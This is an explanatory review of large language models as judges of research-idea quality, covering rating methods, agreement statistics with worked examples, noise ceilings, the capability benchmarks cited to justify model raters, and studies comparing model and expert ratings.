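# Large language models as judges of idea quality, and the capability benchmarks cited for using them as raters

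## What does a model do when it rates an idea, and what would count as doing it well?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rate ideas as well as write them. A person or a program gives the model a description of an idea and a rubric (a set of criteria with a scale), and the model returns a score or a verdict, usually with reasons. A model used this way is called a model rater or model judge. Interest in the practice has grown with automated research, because a system that produces thousands of ideas needs to discard most of them, and experts are slow and expensive. Nobody has carried out the ideas yet, so the model has no results to look at when it rates them.

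Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, ran this exercise on 1,099 proposals, which they extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. One proposal concerned speech software. Video of the speaker helps such software in noisy conditions, but it requires a camera and more computation. The team behind this proposal planned to train the software on sound and video together, then run it on sound alone, with an extra module to estimate what the video would have contributed. They expected it to outperform software trained only on sound while using less computation than the full audiovisual version, and they planned three experiments.

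The prompt told the model to act as an expert reviewer and rate the plan "low" or "high". "Low" meant a vague or trivial hypothesis, missing controls, weak metrics or fundamental flaws, and "high" meant a clear hypothesis with rigorous, controlled experiments. The model had to justify its choice step by step and give its confidence from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a nine-step justification that listed as a strength a control matched in size to the new system. It also listed two weaknesses: the plan promised efficiency without including any measure of it, such as delay or memory use, and it had few ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes). GPT-5.4 then rated the plan "high", as did Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

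The conference's reviewers had given the paper a low soundness score, mainly because of unfair comparisons and missing ablations. They had read the whole paper, including the results, so they were judging something slightly different from what the models judged. Still, GPT-5.4 listed the ablation problem as a weakness and approved the plan anyway.

Automated research systems use verdicts like this to filter their own output. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model write 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, removed the duplicates, and had a model rank the rest. Other systems run tournaments in which a model compares ideas in pairs. Researchers also use model raters to compare idea-writing systems with each other, or AI ideas with human ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, relied largely on scores from two models to compare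 eleven systems. Funders and firms have begun to try model raters on grant applications and business ideas.

### The qualities in a rubric

Novelty is how far an idea differs in substance from earlier work. Soundness is whether a proposed study could properly test its own hypothesis, and feasibility is whether anyone could carry it out with realistic means. One reviewer recruited by Si and his co-authors objected that a plan wasn't feasible because it required fine-tuning a model with 176 billion parameters. Expected effectiveness is a forecast of whether the method would work better than existing ones if someone ran it. Eventual impact is how much the idea later changes what other people do.

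Studies use words like "soundness" and "novelty" differently. Ho and colleagues use "soundness" to describe the experimental design. Liu and colleagues use it to mean that the core argument holds together, and they told their judges not to deduct points just because experiments were missing. Their "novelty" score is for whether an idea opens an inspiring new perspective, which they say it can do even if its mechanism already exists in the literature. They score the comparison with earlier work separately, as "contribution". Two papers can therefore both report that a model rates novelty well but mean different things by it.

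In practice, the weight given to each quality also varies between groups of raters. When Si and colleagues collected 298 expert reviews of ideas about prompting language models, the overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated hypotheses that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. When they judged whether they would pursue a hypothesis, its probability of being true weighed more than twice as much as its novelty. The likely reason is that scientists lose months of work if they pursue an exciting idea that fails, while reviewers lose nothing. A single overall score hides how the qualities were weighted, so it matters which quality a model was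 rating and for whom.

### One idea at a time, or two

A model can judge ideas pointwise, giving each one a number or a yes or no, or pairwise, picking the better of two. A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either idea is good, since the better of two bad ideas still wins, but pairwise judgement seems to be easier for models. Si and colleagues found that models were poorly calibrated when asked directly for a paper's review score, but did better than chance when choosing between an accepted and a rejected paper.

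*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) used a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, to turn pairwise choices into scores. Each idea is paired with another that has a similar running total, and the winner gains a point, so after five rounds every idea has a score from 0 to 5. The model judged each pair six times, three times in each order, because models tend to favour an idea for its position. The idea chosen more often won the pairing, and an even split counted as a tie.

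Developers can also train a reward model on people's preferences to give each idea a single score, rather than prompting a general model with a rubric. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer idea A to idea B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, a lead of 1 for A means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Bao and colleagues used this method with an extra term for the size of the gap in ratings.

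Any of these raters can also use retrieval, in which the model is given earlier papers or search results to consult. Sternlicht and colleagues supplied five related abstracts. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searches papers, web pages and code repositories and keeps up to ten items of each kind. A rater that reads work from after the idea appeared will find the idea unoriginal or learn how it turned out, so both teams excluded evidence from after a cutoff date.

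### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent ratings are when the same rater scores an idea again or a different rater scores it. Validity is how well the ratings measure the quality they are meant to. For example, a rater that scored proposals by word count would be perfectly reliable, but its ratings would be invalid for nearly every purpose.

Reliability is much easier to test than validity because it doesn't require correct answers. Sternlicht and colleagues point out that if two reasonable versions of a prompt produce opposite verdicts on which of two ideas is more novel, the verdicts cannot both be right. Testing validity requires evidence from outside the model. In one useful test, Liu and colleagues had a system describe the same ideas at greater length without changing the core of each idea. The average soundness score for one of their workflows rose from 3.79 to 4.08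 out of 5, and they concluded that this score mainly tracks how detailed the description is.

Models can look like better judges than they are because their ratings are often more consistent than people's. Si and colleagues warn that a model that agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other may only be "trading variance for bias". The errors of ten human reviewers partly cancel, but averaging repeated ratings from one model does not remove its fixed bias toward a certain kind of prose.

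### What to check a rating against

Researchers check model ratings against expert opinion, against results once someone has tried the idea, and against later influence.

Experts can judge every quality in a rubric within weeks. But they disagree with one another, and they read the same text as the model, so a persuasive write-up can mislead both. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. A reviewer's score is a proxy label, a stand-in for true quality. In SoundnessBench, the scores are also an indirect measure of the proposals, because the reviewers had seen results that the proposals omit. Ho and colleagues therefore had twelve researchers judge 327 of the proposals again from the plan alone.

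Results show whether an idea works, which a reader cannot settle from the text alone. In a blind test on 26 research seeds, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) found that a model given only the text often could not tell an executed idea from an untested one. But trials are expensive, so few ideas get one, and those few are rarely a random sample. A good idea can also fail because it was executed badly. A sound study can be worth doing even if its answer is negative, and success is no evidence that the idea was new.

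Later influence, which researchers usually measure by citations or where a paper appeared, comes closest to what funders care about. However, it takes years to show, exists only for ideas that became papers, and depends partly on the authors' fame and the field's habits. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) describes a comparison by Thelwall in which how closely ChatGPT's quality scores matched citations varied substantially by field. The comparison used finished papers, and a poor match may reflect a field's citation habits as much as the model's judgment.

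### Measuring agreement

Suppose experts give four ideas 9, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10, and a model gives the same four 7.4, 7.2, 7.3 and 7.0. The model orders five of the six possible pairs as the experts do and reverses only the middle two ideas, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, where guessing would give 50%. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two full rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Its formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of ideas and d is the difference between an idea's two ranks. Two ideas are each one place off, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.83.

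With a pass mark of 5, the experts pass two of the four ideas and the model passes all four. Its false-positive rate, the share of bad ideas that a rater approves, is therefore 100%. This is an example of scale compression, in which a rater gives nearly every idea a similar and usually favourable score. Correlations do not measure this problem. A rater that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside the share of good ideas that the rater approves.

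Pairwise accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are tested. Qiao and colleagues' system chose correctly in 81% of pairs that compared an idea from a rejected paper with one from a highlighted paper. When the two papers were only one grade apart, its accuracy was 63%.

Raw agreement, the percentage of ideas that get the same label from rater and experts, is the easiest figure to misread. Take 100 ideas of which the experts call 80 good and 20 bad, and two raters:

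| Rater | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 100% |
| Tells some apart | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 0.38 | 50% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, using the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The rater in the bottom row and the experts each approve 80 of the 100 ideas, so by chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. The same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when the labels are more lopsided. If the rater and the experts each approved 90 of the 100 ideas, chance agreement would be 82%, and a raw agreement of 80% would be worse than chance.

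Some real models give almost every idea the same label. In SoundnessBench, 641 of the 1,099 proposals are labeled "high", so a rater that always answered "high" would be right 58% of the time. Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 99.4% of the high-soundness proposals and 98% of the low-soundness ones, for a raw agreement of 59% and a kappa of about 0.02. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the systems they compared with their own also gave mainly one or two labels. Over 60% of their ideas came from rejected papers, and in sorting ideas into three grades, five of the six rival systems did worse than a rater that rejected everything.

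### How much agreement is possible

No rater can agree perfectly with experts who disagree among themselves. The highest agreement any rater could reach with them is called the noise ceiling. A short calculation gives this ceiling and the agreement to expect from one more expert, which is a more useful figure.

Treat each expert's score as a part that all experts share plus a private error, with errors that are independent and equally large. Scale the scores so that each expert's have a variance of 1. Two experts have only the shared part in common, so their correlation r equals the variance of that part, and the error has variance 1 − r. Averaging k experts leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the error variance to (1 − r)/k. The variance of the average is therefore r + (1 − r)/k, which is the same as (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. A new expert, equally good, has a covariance of r with that average.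 Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

Liu and colleagues had three experts score 72 ideas, and the experts correlated with one another at 0.57. With r = 0.57 and k = 3, the formula gives a rater as good as one more expert a correlation of 0.57 / √0.713, or about 0.67, with the panel's average score. A rater with no private error would reach √0.57 / √0.713, or about 0.89, which is the noise ceiling in the strict sense. A model could therefore predict the panel better than a single expert does. The "shared part" of the experts' scores may include a shared fashion as well as true quality.

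The same study reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts at 0.59 and describes this as human-level agreement. That is right if 0.59 is the average of the model's correlations with each expert. If it is the model's correlation with the mean of all three experts' ratings, the fair comparison is 0.67, and the model falls short.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) states explicitly that the model scores were compared with the average of two experts' scores. The experts correlated with each other at 0.56. The three best models correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which the paper calls comparable. By the formula, a third expert would have correlated with that average at 0.63. With only 50 proposals, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.37 to 0.75, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

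Agreement with experts on pairwise choices also has a ceiling. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 58% of the time. Suppose every pair was equally hard and each expert independently picked the better report with probability 0.7. Two experts would then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the observed rate. Under these assumptions, a rater that always picked the better report would agree with any one expert only 70% of the time.

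## Which capability benchmarks are cited to justify model raters, and what do they measure?

Agreement with experts is the most direct reason to trust a model's ratings of ideas, but some teams cite the model's general abilities instead. Three systems that write or rank research ideas show how much these justifications vary.

### Three justifications

Google's Co-Scientist writes biomedical hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament in which a Gemini model compares them in pairs. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises more after a win against a stronger opponent. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to check whether higher ratings mean better results. They gave the system each question as if it were a research goal and let the tournament rate the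 answers without the answer key. They sorted the answers into bands of 50 rating points and counted how many in each band were correct. Higher-rated answers tended to be correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

This does test the ranking, but only for a narrow kind of quality. Every GPQA question has a known answer, so answers are scored on correctness and not on novelty or importance, and an original answer is usually wrong. The team still used the same ratings to conclude that hypotheses got better with more computation across 203 research goals, and that the system improved on biomedical experts' best guesses for 15 hard problems. They also had experts rate the system's output blind on 11 problems and tested some hypotheses in the laboratory. These checks are much better evidence about the quality of ideas, though they cover far fewer ideas.

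*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark that compares models at writing scientific ideas from a single keyword. The judges are the ten highest-scoring models on LiveBench, with a limit of two per organisation. LiveBench is a general test that includes reasoning, coding and mathematics. Three judges score each idea, and no model judges its own. The paper compares the judges with human experts only for ideas about partial differential equations.

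The team's own results cast some doubt on this choice, because LiveBench scores correlated only weakly (0.36) with scores for writing ideas. The team concluded that general ability is a poor guide to how well a model writes ideas. It could still be a good guide to how well a model judges them. But the judges gave the idea-writing scores, so the weak correlation might also mean that their scores were noisy.

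Liu and colleagues relied on their own study of agreement with human experts, which is the right kind of evidence. However, they used two judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and only Astra was among the five models in that study. Readers who trust Opus 5.5's scores must do so for other reasons, most obviously that it is also a very capable model.

### Tests of knowledge

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A typical physics question gives the lifetimes of two excited quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model must pick which of four energy differences is large enough to tell the states apart. A state with lifetime τ has an energy spread of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option is larger. The score is the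 percentage of correct choices, and guessing gives 25%.

GPQA Diamond, the most cited subset of GPQA, keeps questions that expert checkers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped it from its main index in September 2026 because the best models now score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

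Humanity's Last Exam covers more subjects, and its questions are harder and often more obscure. In one published example, the model has to say how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Many questions need a short written answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the answer key. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published that November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest HLE-Diamond score and GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

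Broad knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro use multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. A medical question might describe a patient's symptoms and offer up to ten diagnoses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out the company's methods, lists MMLU-Pro as a legacy test alongside GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam. The company's newer knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, has one score for correct answers and another for how well the model avoids making up answers. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places for correct answers on this test.

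### Long tasks, forecasts and proofs

FrontierCode 2.0 tests models on real coding tasks and bases their grades on whether the software's maintainers would accept their changes. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that a model carries out at the command line. A typical task might be to analyse a dataset and save the result for a script to check. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra led the science tasks.

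Other tests of professional work are far from saturated. On GDP.pdf, a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion that experts wrote for it. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% when Artificial Analysis added the test in September. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on high-value work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and the best scored 12%.

Forecasting contests are more like idea rating, because the forecaster commits to an answer before anyone knows the outcome. A typical question is whether a central bank will raise interest rates by a certain date, and the answer is a probability. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many questions, people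 and models score better when their probabilities match how often events occur. But the organisers have to choose questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. Winning every such contest would show that a model can estimate whether a method will beat a named rival on a named test, but not that it can tell whether the method is worth developing.

The best evidence of reasoning comes from mathematics. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten that version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz,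 *AI #196*, 2026). A high GPQA score could partly reflect questions that the model saw in training, but Claude could not have seen this proof in training because nobody had found it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. For the paper, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

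Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics but wanted more care from people who treat the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning" in general. This problem is greater with GPQA. A good score is evidence that a model can answer hard science questions. Inferring from this that the model can reason scientifically needs further support, and inferring that it also has good judgement about hypotheses needs more still.

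*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a benchmark measures a given ability. Convergent validity means different tests of the same ability give similar results, as several mathematics benchmarks should. Discriminant validity means the results also distinguish that ability from others. GPQA would therefore be a good stand-in for judging ideas if its scores tracked direct measures of judging ideas, and did so more closely than they tracked, say, coding scores.

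Capability benchmarks do not necessarily all measure one general ability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. These gaps are small, but the models' order changed between mathematics and software engineering, even though both have largely checkable answers.

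### The argument from capability to judgement

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model has an expert's knowledge of the field.
2. The model reasons as well as an expert.
3. Judging ideas requires only knowledge and reasoning.
4. Therefore, the model judges ideas as well as an expert.

None of the three teams states this assumption so directly, but choosing judges from a leaderboard makes sense only if something like it is true. Developers encourage the same inference. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work in the same announcement that lists the model's benchmark scores.

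A low score on these benchmarks is a good reason to reject a model as a judge. Judging ideas requires knowing prior work and spotting errors, and the benchmarks test much of what those abilities depend on. A rater that doesn't know the earlier work can't tell a new idea from an old one, and one that can't do the physics won't notice that a proposed instrument lacks the resolution it needs. If a funder knows only that one of two models scores much higher, it should choose that one. Liu and colleagues' agreement study supports this, since stronger models agreed more closely with the experts. But a high score only removes one reason to reject the model, and by late 2026 GPQA hardly helps a funder choose among the leading models, since they all do well on it.

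The first premise is close to true for settled, published knowledge. Public tests call for some caution because their questions can leak into training data. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K. Partly for this reason, 60% of Artificial Analysis' index now comes from tests with private questions or answers.

A bigger problem is that judging an idea often depends on knowing very recent work. When Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist's reviewing component ideas that were already in published papers, the average novelty score it gave them was 6.14 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. Retrieval can therefore supply much of the missing published work, but not unpublished information that an expert may well know, such as that two laboratories tried something similar and gave up.

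The second premise is now very strong for mathematics. Finding a long proof also involves choosing between untried approaches, which is a form of idea rating. But a model working on a proof can try an approach and drop it if it fails, and the checker will catch any false step. A model rating a grant proposal gets no such feedback and has to reach a probable conclusion from incomplete evidence. Finding a proof is weaker evidence of that skill.

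The third premise is the weakest. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that current benchmarks leave several mental abilities largely unmeasured. Two of them, metacognition and abductive reasoning, matter for rating ideas. Metacognition is awareness of one's own thinking, which a rater needs to recognise when it can't tell whether a plan will work. Abductive reasoning is inferring the most plausible explanation of the evidence. Models may have these abilities, but because few benchmarks measure them, high benchmark scores don't show that they do.

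Judging ideas also involves deciding how much each quality matters, which depends on who is asking. Some of the disagreement among the experts in Liu and colleagues' study is noise, and some may come from differences in knowledge. If part of it comes from different views of what is worth doing, more knowledge and better reasoning would not remove that part.

### Checkable answers and judgements of worth

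Most benchmarks avoid such disagreement by design. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that experts got right, so experts had to agree on the answer. A benchmark of ideas built in the same way would exclude the ideas that divide experts, which are the ones funders most want help with. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, and 40.7% used no other method. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, complained that Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath test "only a very narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions". The mathematical results of 2026 make "very narrow" hard to defend, but both benchmarks do test only closed-ended questions.

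Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and how it performs on open-ended ones. Their evidence for this gap is the first result from a series of open-ended evaluations in which AI agents tried to do research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

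That result is about doing research, and an agent can write a bad paper from a good idea by carrying it out badly. It is still relevant to judgement, because an agent with an expert's judgement should have noticed that its paper wasn't good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap when Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

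One likely cause of the gap is that developers can train a model on millions of mathematics answers marked by a program, but no program can judge whether a research question was worth asking. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right that the gap is growing, each new record on a test with checkable answers is weaker evidence about a model's judgement than the one before.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because a model can have an ability and fail to use it when rating, as GPT-5.4 did with the speech-software proposal. Benchmarks of judging, such as RewardBench, come closer to testing whether a model uses its abilities when it rates. In RewardBench, a model has to pick the better of two responses.

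## How closely do models agree with experts about the quality of ideas?

In 2024, many teams that built idea-writing systems relied on models to rate the output. Si and colleagues tested such raters against expert reviews they had collected. They took the ideas in the top and bottom quarters by average review score and counted how often a rater placed the top ideas in the upper half of its own ranking and the bottom ideas in the lower half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 53.3% when it compared ideas in pairs and 51.7% when it rated them one at a time. GPT-4o scored 45.0% in pairs and 50.0% one at a time. The reviewer built into AI Scientist, an automated research system, scored 43.3%.

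For a human comparison, the study split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of ideas. The other group agreed 56.1% of the time. By the same measure, reviewers agreed 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and 71.9% of the time on language-model papers at ICLR 2024. Conference reviewers probably agree more often because they can see results.

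The models had an easier target than the reviewers did, because the team compared them with the average of all the reviews, which is less noisy than the average of half of them. The models still scored slightly lower. All five of their scores are multiples of 1/60 (53.3% is 32 out of 60), so the test set probably contained 60 ideas, and the gap between Claude and the reviewers amounts to fewer than two ideas. The 95% interval for Claude's score runs from about 41% to 66%, so Claude could have been as good as a reviewer or no better than random guessing.

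The study used Claude to pick the best machine-written ideas, and its picks are better evidence against it. One of the researchers separately picked 49 ideas from the same pool. Only 17 of them were also Claude's picks, and the expert reviewers tended to score the researcher's selection higher than Claude's on every measure.

The team had chosen Claude because it did well on conference submissions rewritten as proposals, picking the accepted one from a pair 71.4% of the time. On untested ideas, its score fell to 53.3%. Human agreement fell by a similar amount, from 71.9% on conference papers to 56.1% on untested ideas. The two pairs of figures come from different tests, but they suggest that much of Claude's fall came from the target becoming harder to predict. Some of it may also be a failure to generalise.

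Si and colleagues' warning about "trading variance for bias" concerned later models, which might match human agreement by relying on features that happen to correlate with quality in one collection of ideas but not in another.

### A survey of preprint authors

Bao and colleagues collected far more data, with 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. They started with 121,640 preprints, which are papers that scientists post online, usually before peer review. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the puzzle that each paper addressed, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. The team then discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to stating a hypothesis, such as the puzzle "does A increase B?", which already contains the hypothesis that A increases B.

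Next, 26 models read the puzzle and background, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The team emailed each author five of these, chosen to differ as much as possible in meaning. At least two came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and at least two from ordinary chat models. After passing a short test on the criteria, the authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. About 6% of the 112,101 scientists invited took part, and these participants resembled the other invitees in age, output and citations.

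Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, then rated the hypotheses with the same rubric. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. Deep Research agreed most closely with the scientists, and the models matched them best on probability of being true. The team also showed each model the scientist's own hypotheses and asked it to judge as that scientist would. This improved agreement in most settings but made no significant difference for Deep Research.

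A correlation of 0.35 is low, but it isn't clear how much higher a person would have scored. Nearly every hypothesis had only one expert rater, so the survey cannot show how well a second scientist would have agreed with the first. The authors who rated the hypotheses had spent months on the same puzzle and often knew from their own data whether a hypothesis was likely to be true, while the models had only a summary of the introduction. All three model judges date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini were cheaper models even then.

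The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI. If this made them all a little harsher, it would lower their average rating without affecting the correlations, so it can't easily explain the figure of 0.35. It could partly explain why they gave lower ratings than the models. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, but they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. This suggests that knowing the source had little effect on quality ratings, and that any prejudice against AI among senior scientists had more effect on what they wanted to work on.

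The team also had models rate the authors' own hypotheses. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues treat this preference for the AI hypotheses as a bias and point out that the scientists' ratings don't support it. But the scientists did not score their own hypotheses for novelty, so their ratings don't contradict it either. In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI also rated the AI ideas as more novel, by about 0.9 points out of 10.

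The survey's design may have added to the gap. Its rubric defined novelty as how much a hypothesis adds to the puzzle and background, both taken from an introduction that the authors had written to lead up to their own hypothesis. That hypothesis would therefore look like the expected next step even if it was new to the field. Models may still favour AI text for reasons unrelated to novelty, but these two averages don't show whether they do.

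### Scores that hardly vary

The models' clearest failure in the survey was scale compression. Scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, but the models rated almost every hypothesis slightly above the middle of the nine-point scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

Bao and colleagues tested models on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses. In each pair, the same scientist had judged both hypotheses and preferred one. The researchers compared the scores each model had given the two hypotheses separately, and also asked the model directly which was better. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the scientist.

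| Judge | Method | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct comparison | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct comparison | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct comparison | 58% | 60% | 53% |

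Most of the results for separate scores are worse than guessing. The test counts ties as errors, such as when a model gives both hypotheses a 7, so a model can do worse than guessing without preferring the worse hypotheses. For example, a model that ties on 40% of pairs and gets 60% of the rest right has an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, the same as Gemini's result for feasibility. So the models could tell some hypotheses apart, but much of this information was missing from their scores.

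Direct comparison rules out ties, but the models' answers changed when the team swapped the order of the hypotheses or replaced "Is A better than B?" with "Is B worse than A?". Asking in both orders and combining the answers, as Sternlicht and colleagues did in their tournament, should cancel much of the effect of order but would not help with the effect of wording.

When a model's scores fall in a narrow range, a funder that wants the best ten of a hundred proposals can partly fix the problem by having the model compare proposals in pairs. The narrow range is a more serious problem for a funder that needs to know whether any of the hundred deserves money.

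### A rater trained on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model on their survey. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and used the Bradley–Terry method with an added margin. For each pair, the training loss is

−ln σ(Δ − λm)

where Δ is the preferred hypothesis's lead in the model's scores, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, λ sets how much that gap counts, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The loss is smaller when the lead is larger.

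Suppose a scientist scored two hypotheses 7 and 4, a difference m of 3, and the model scores the better one higher by 1. Without the margin, σ(1) is 73%, which counts as a fairly good prediction in training. With λ = 1, this falls to σ(−2), or 12%, so training pushes the two scores much further apart. The margin therefore works against scale compression, but it didn't help in medicine, where the best value of λ was 0. The best value was 1 for biology and social science and 0.1 for chemistry.

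The team used only the four consecutive pairs from each scientist's five hypotheses (first and second, second and third, and so on). When they included pairs whose order followed from the others, the model memorised the training data, getting nearly 90% of the training pairs right but fewer than 60% of the new ones.

The trained models did well on scientists' ratings they had not seen. The version trained on biology agreed with biologists on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social-science version got 64%, 62% and 67%. Three of the four top-ranked models on RewardBench got only between 47% and 55%. Those models are good at predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, but this skill barely helped them predict which of two hypotheses a scientist prefers.

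The paper's stronger claim is that its reward models "exceed inter-reviewer agreement", which it puts at 61.0%. That number comes from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, many of them in computer science, rather than from the survey. The team took pairs of papers and checked how often, for example, the papers' first reviewers and second reviewers preferred the same paper.

This comparison favours the reward model. Papers A and B usually have different first reviewers, so B can score higher just because its reviewer is more generous. The same can happen with the second reviewers. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their figure lower than the best agreement people could reach. In the survey, one scientist rated both hypotheses in each pair, so differences in generosity don't affect which scores higher. The conference reviewers also judged finished papers, mostly in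 other fields, and gave overall scores rather than scores for novelty, feasibility or probability.

The model doesn't always beat the reviewers' figure of 61%, even if that were the right target. A general version trained on all four fields scored 57% on feasibility in biology and 59% in chemistry. A version trained only on chemistry scored 48% on feasibility, which is no better than guessing. When the team compared possible starting models, Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy on new pairs levelled off at about 61%.

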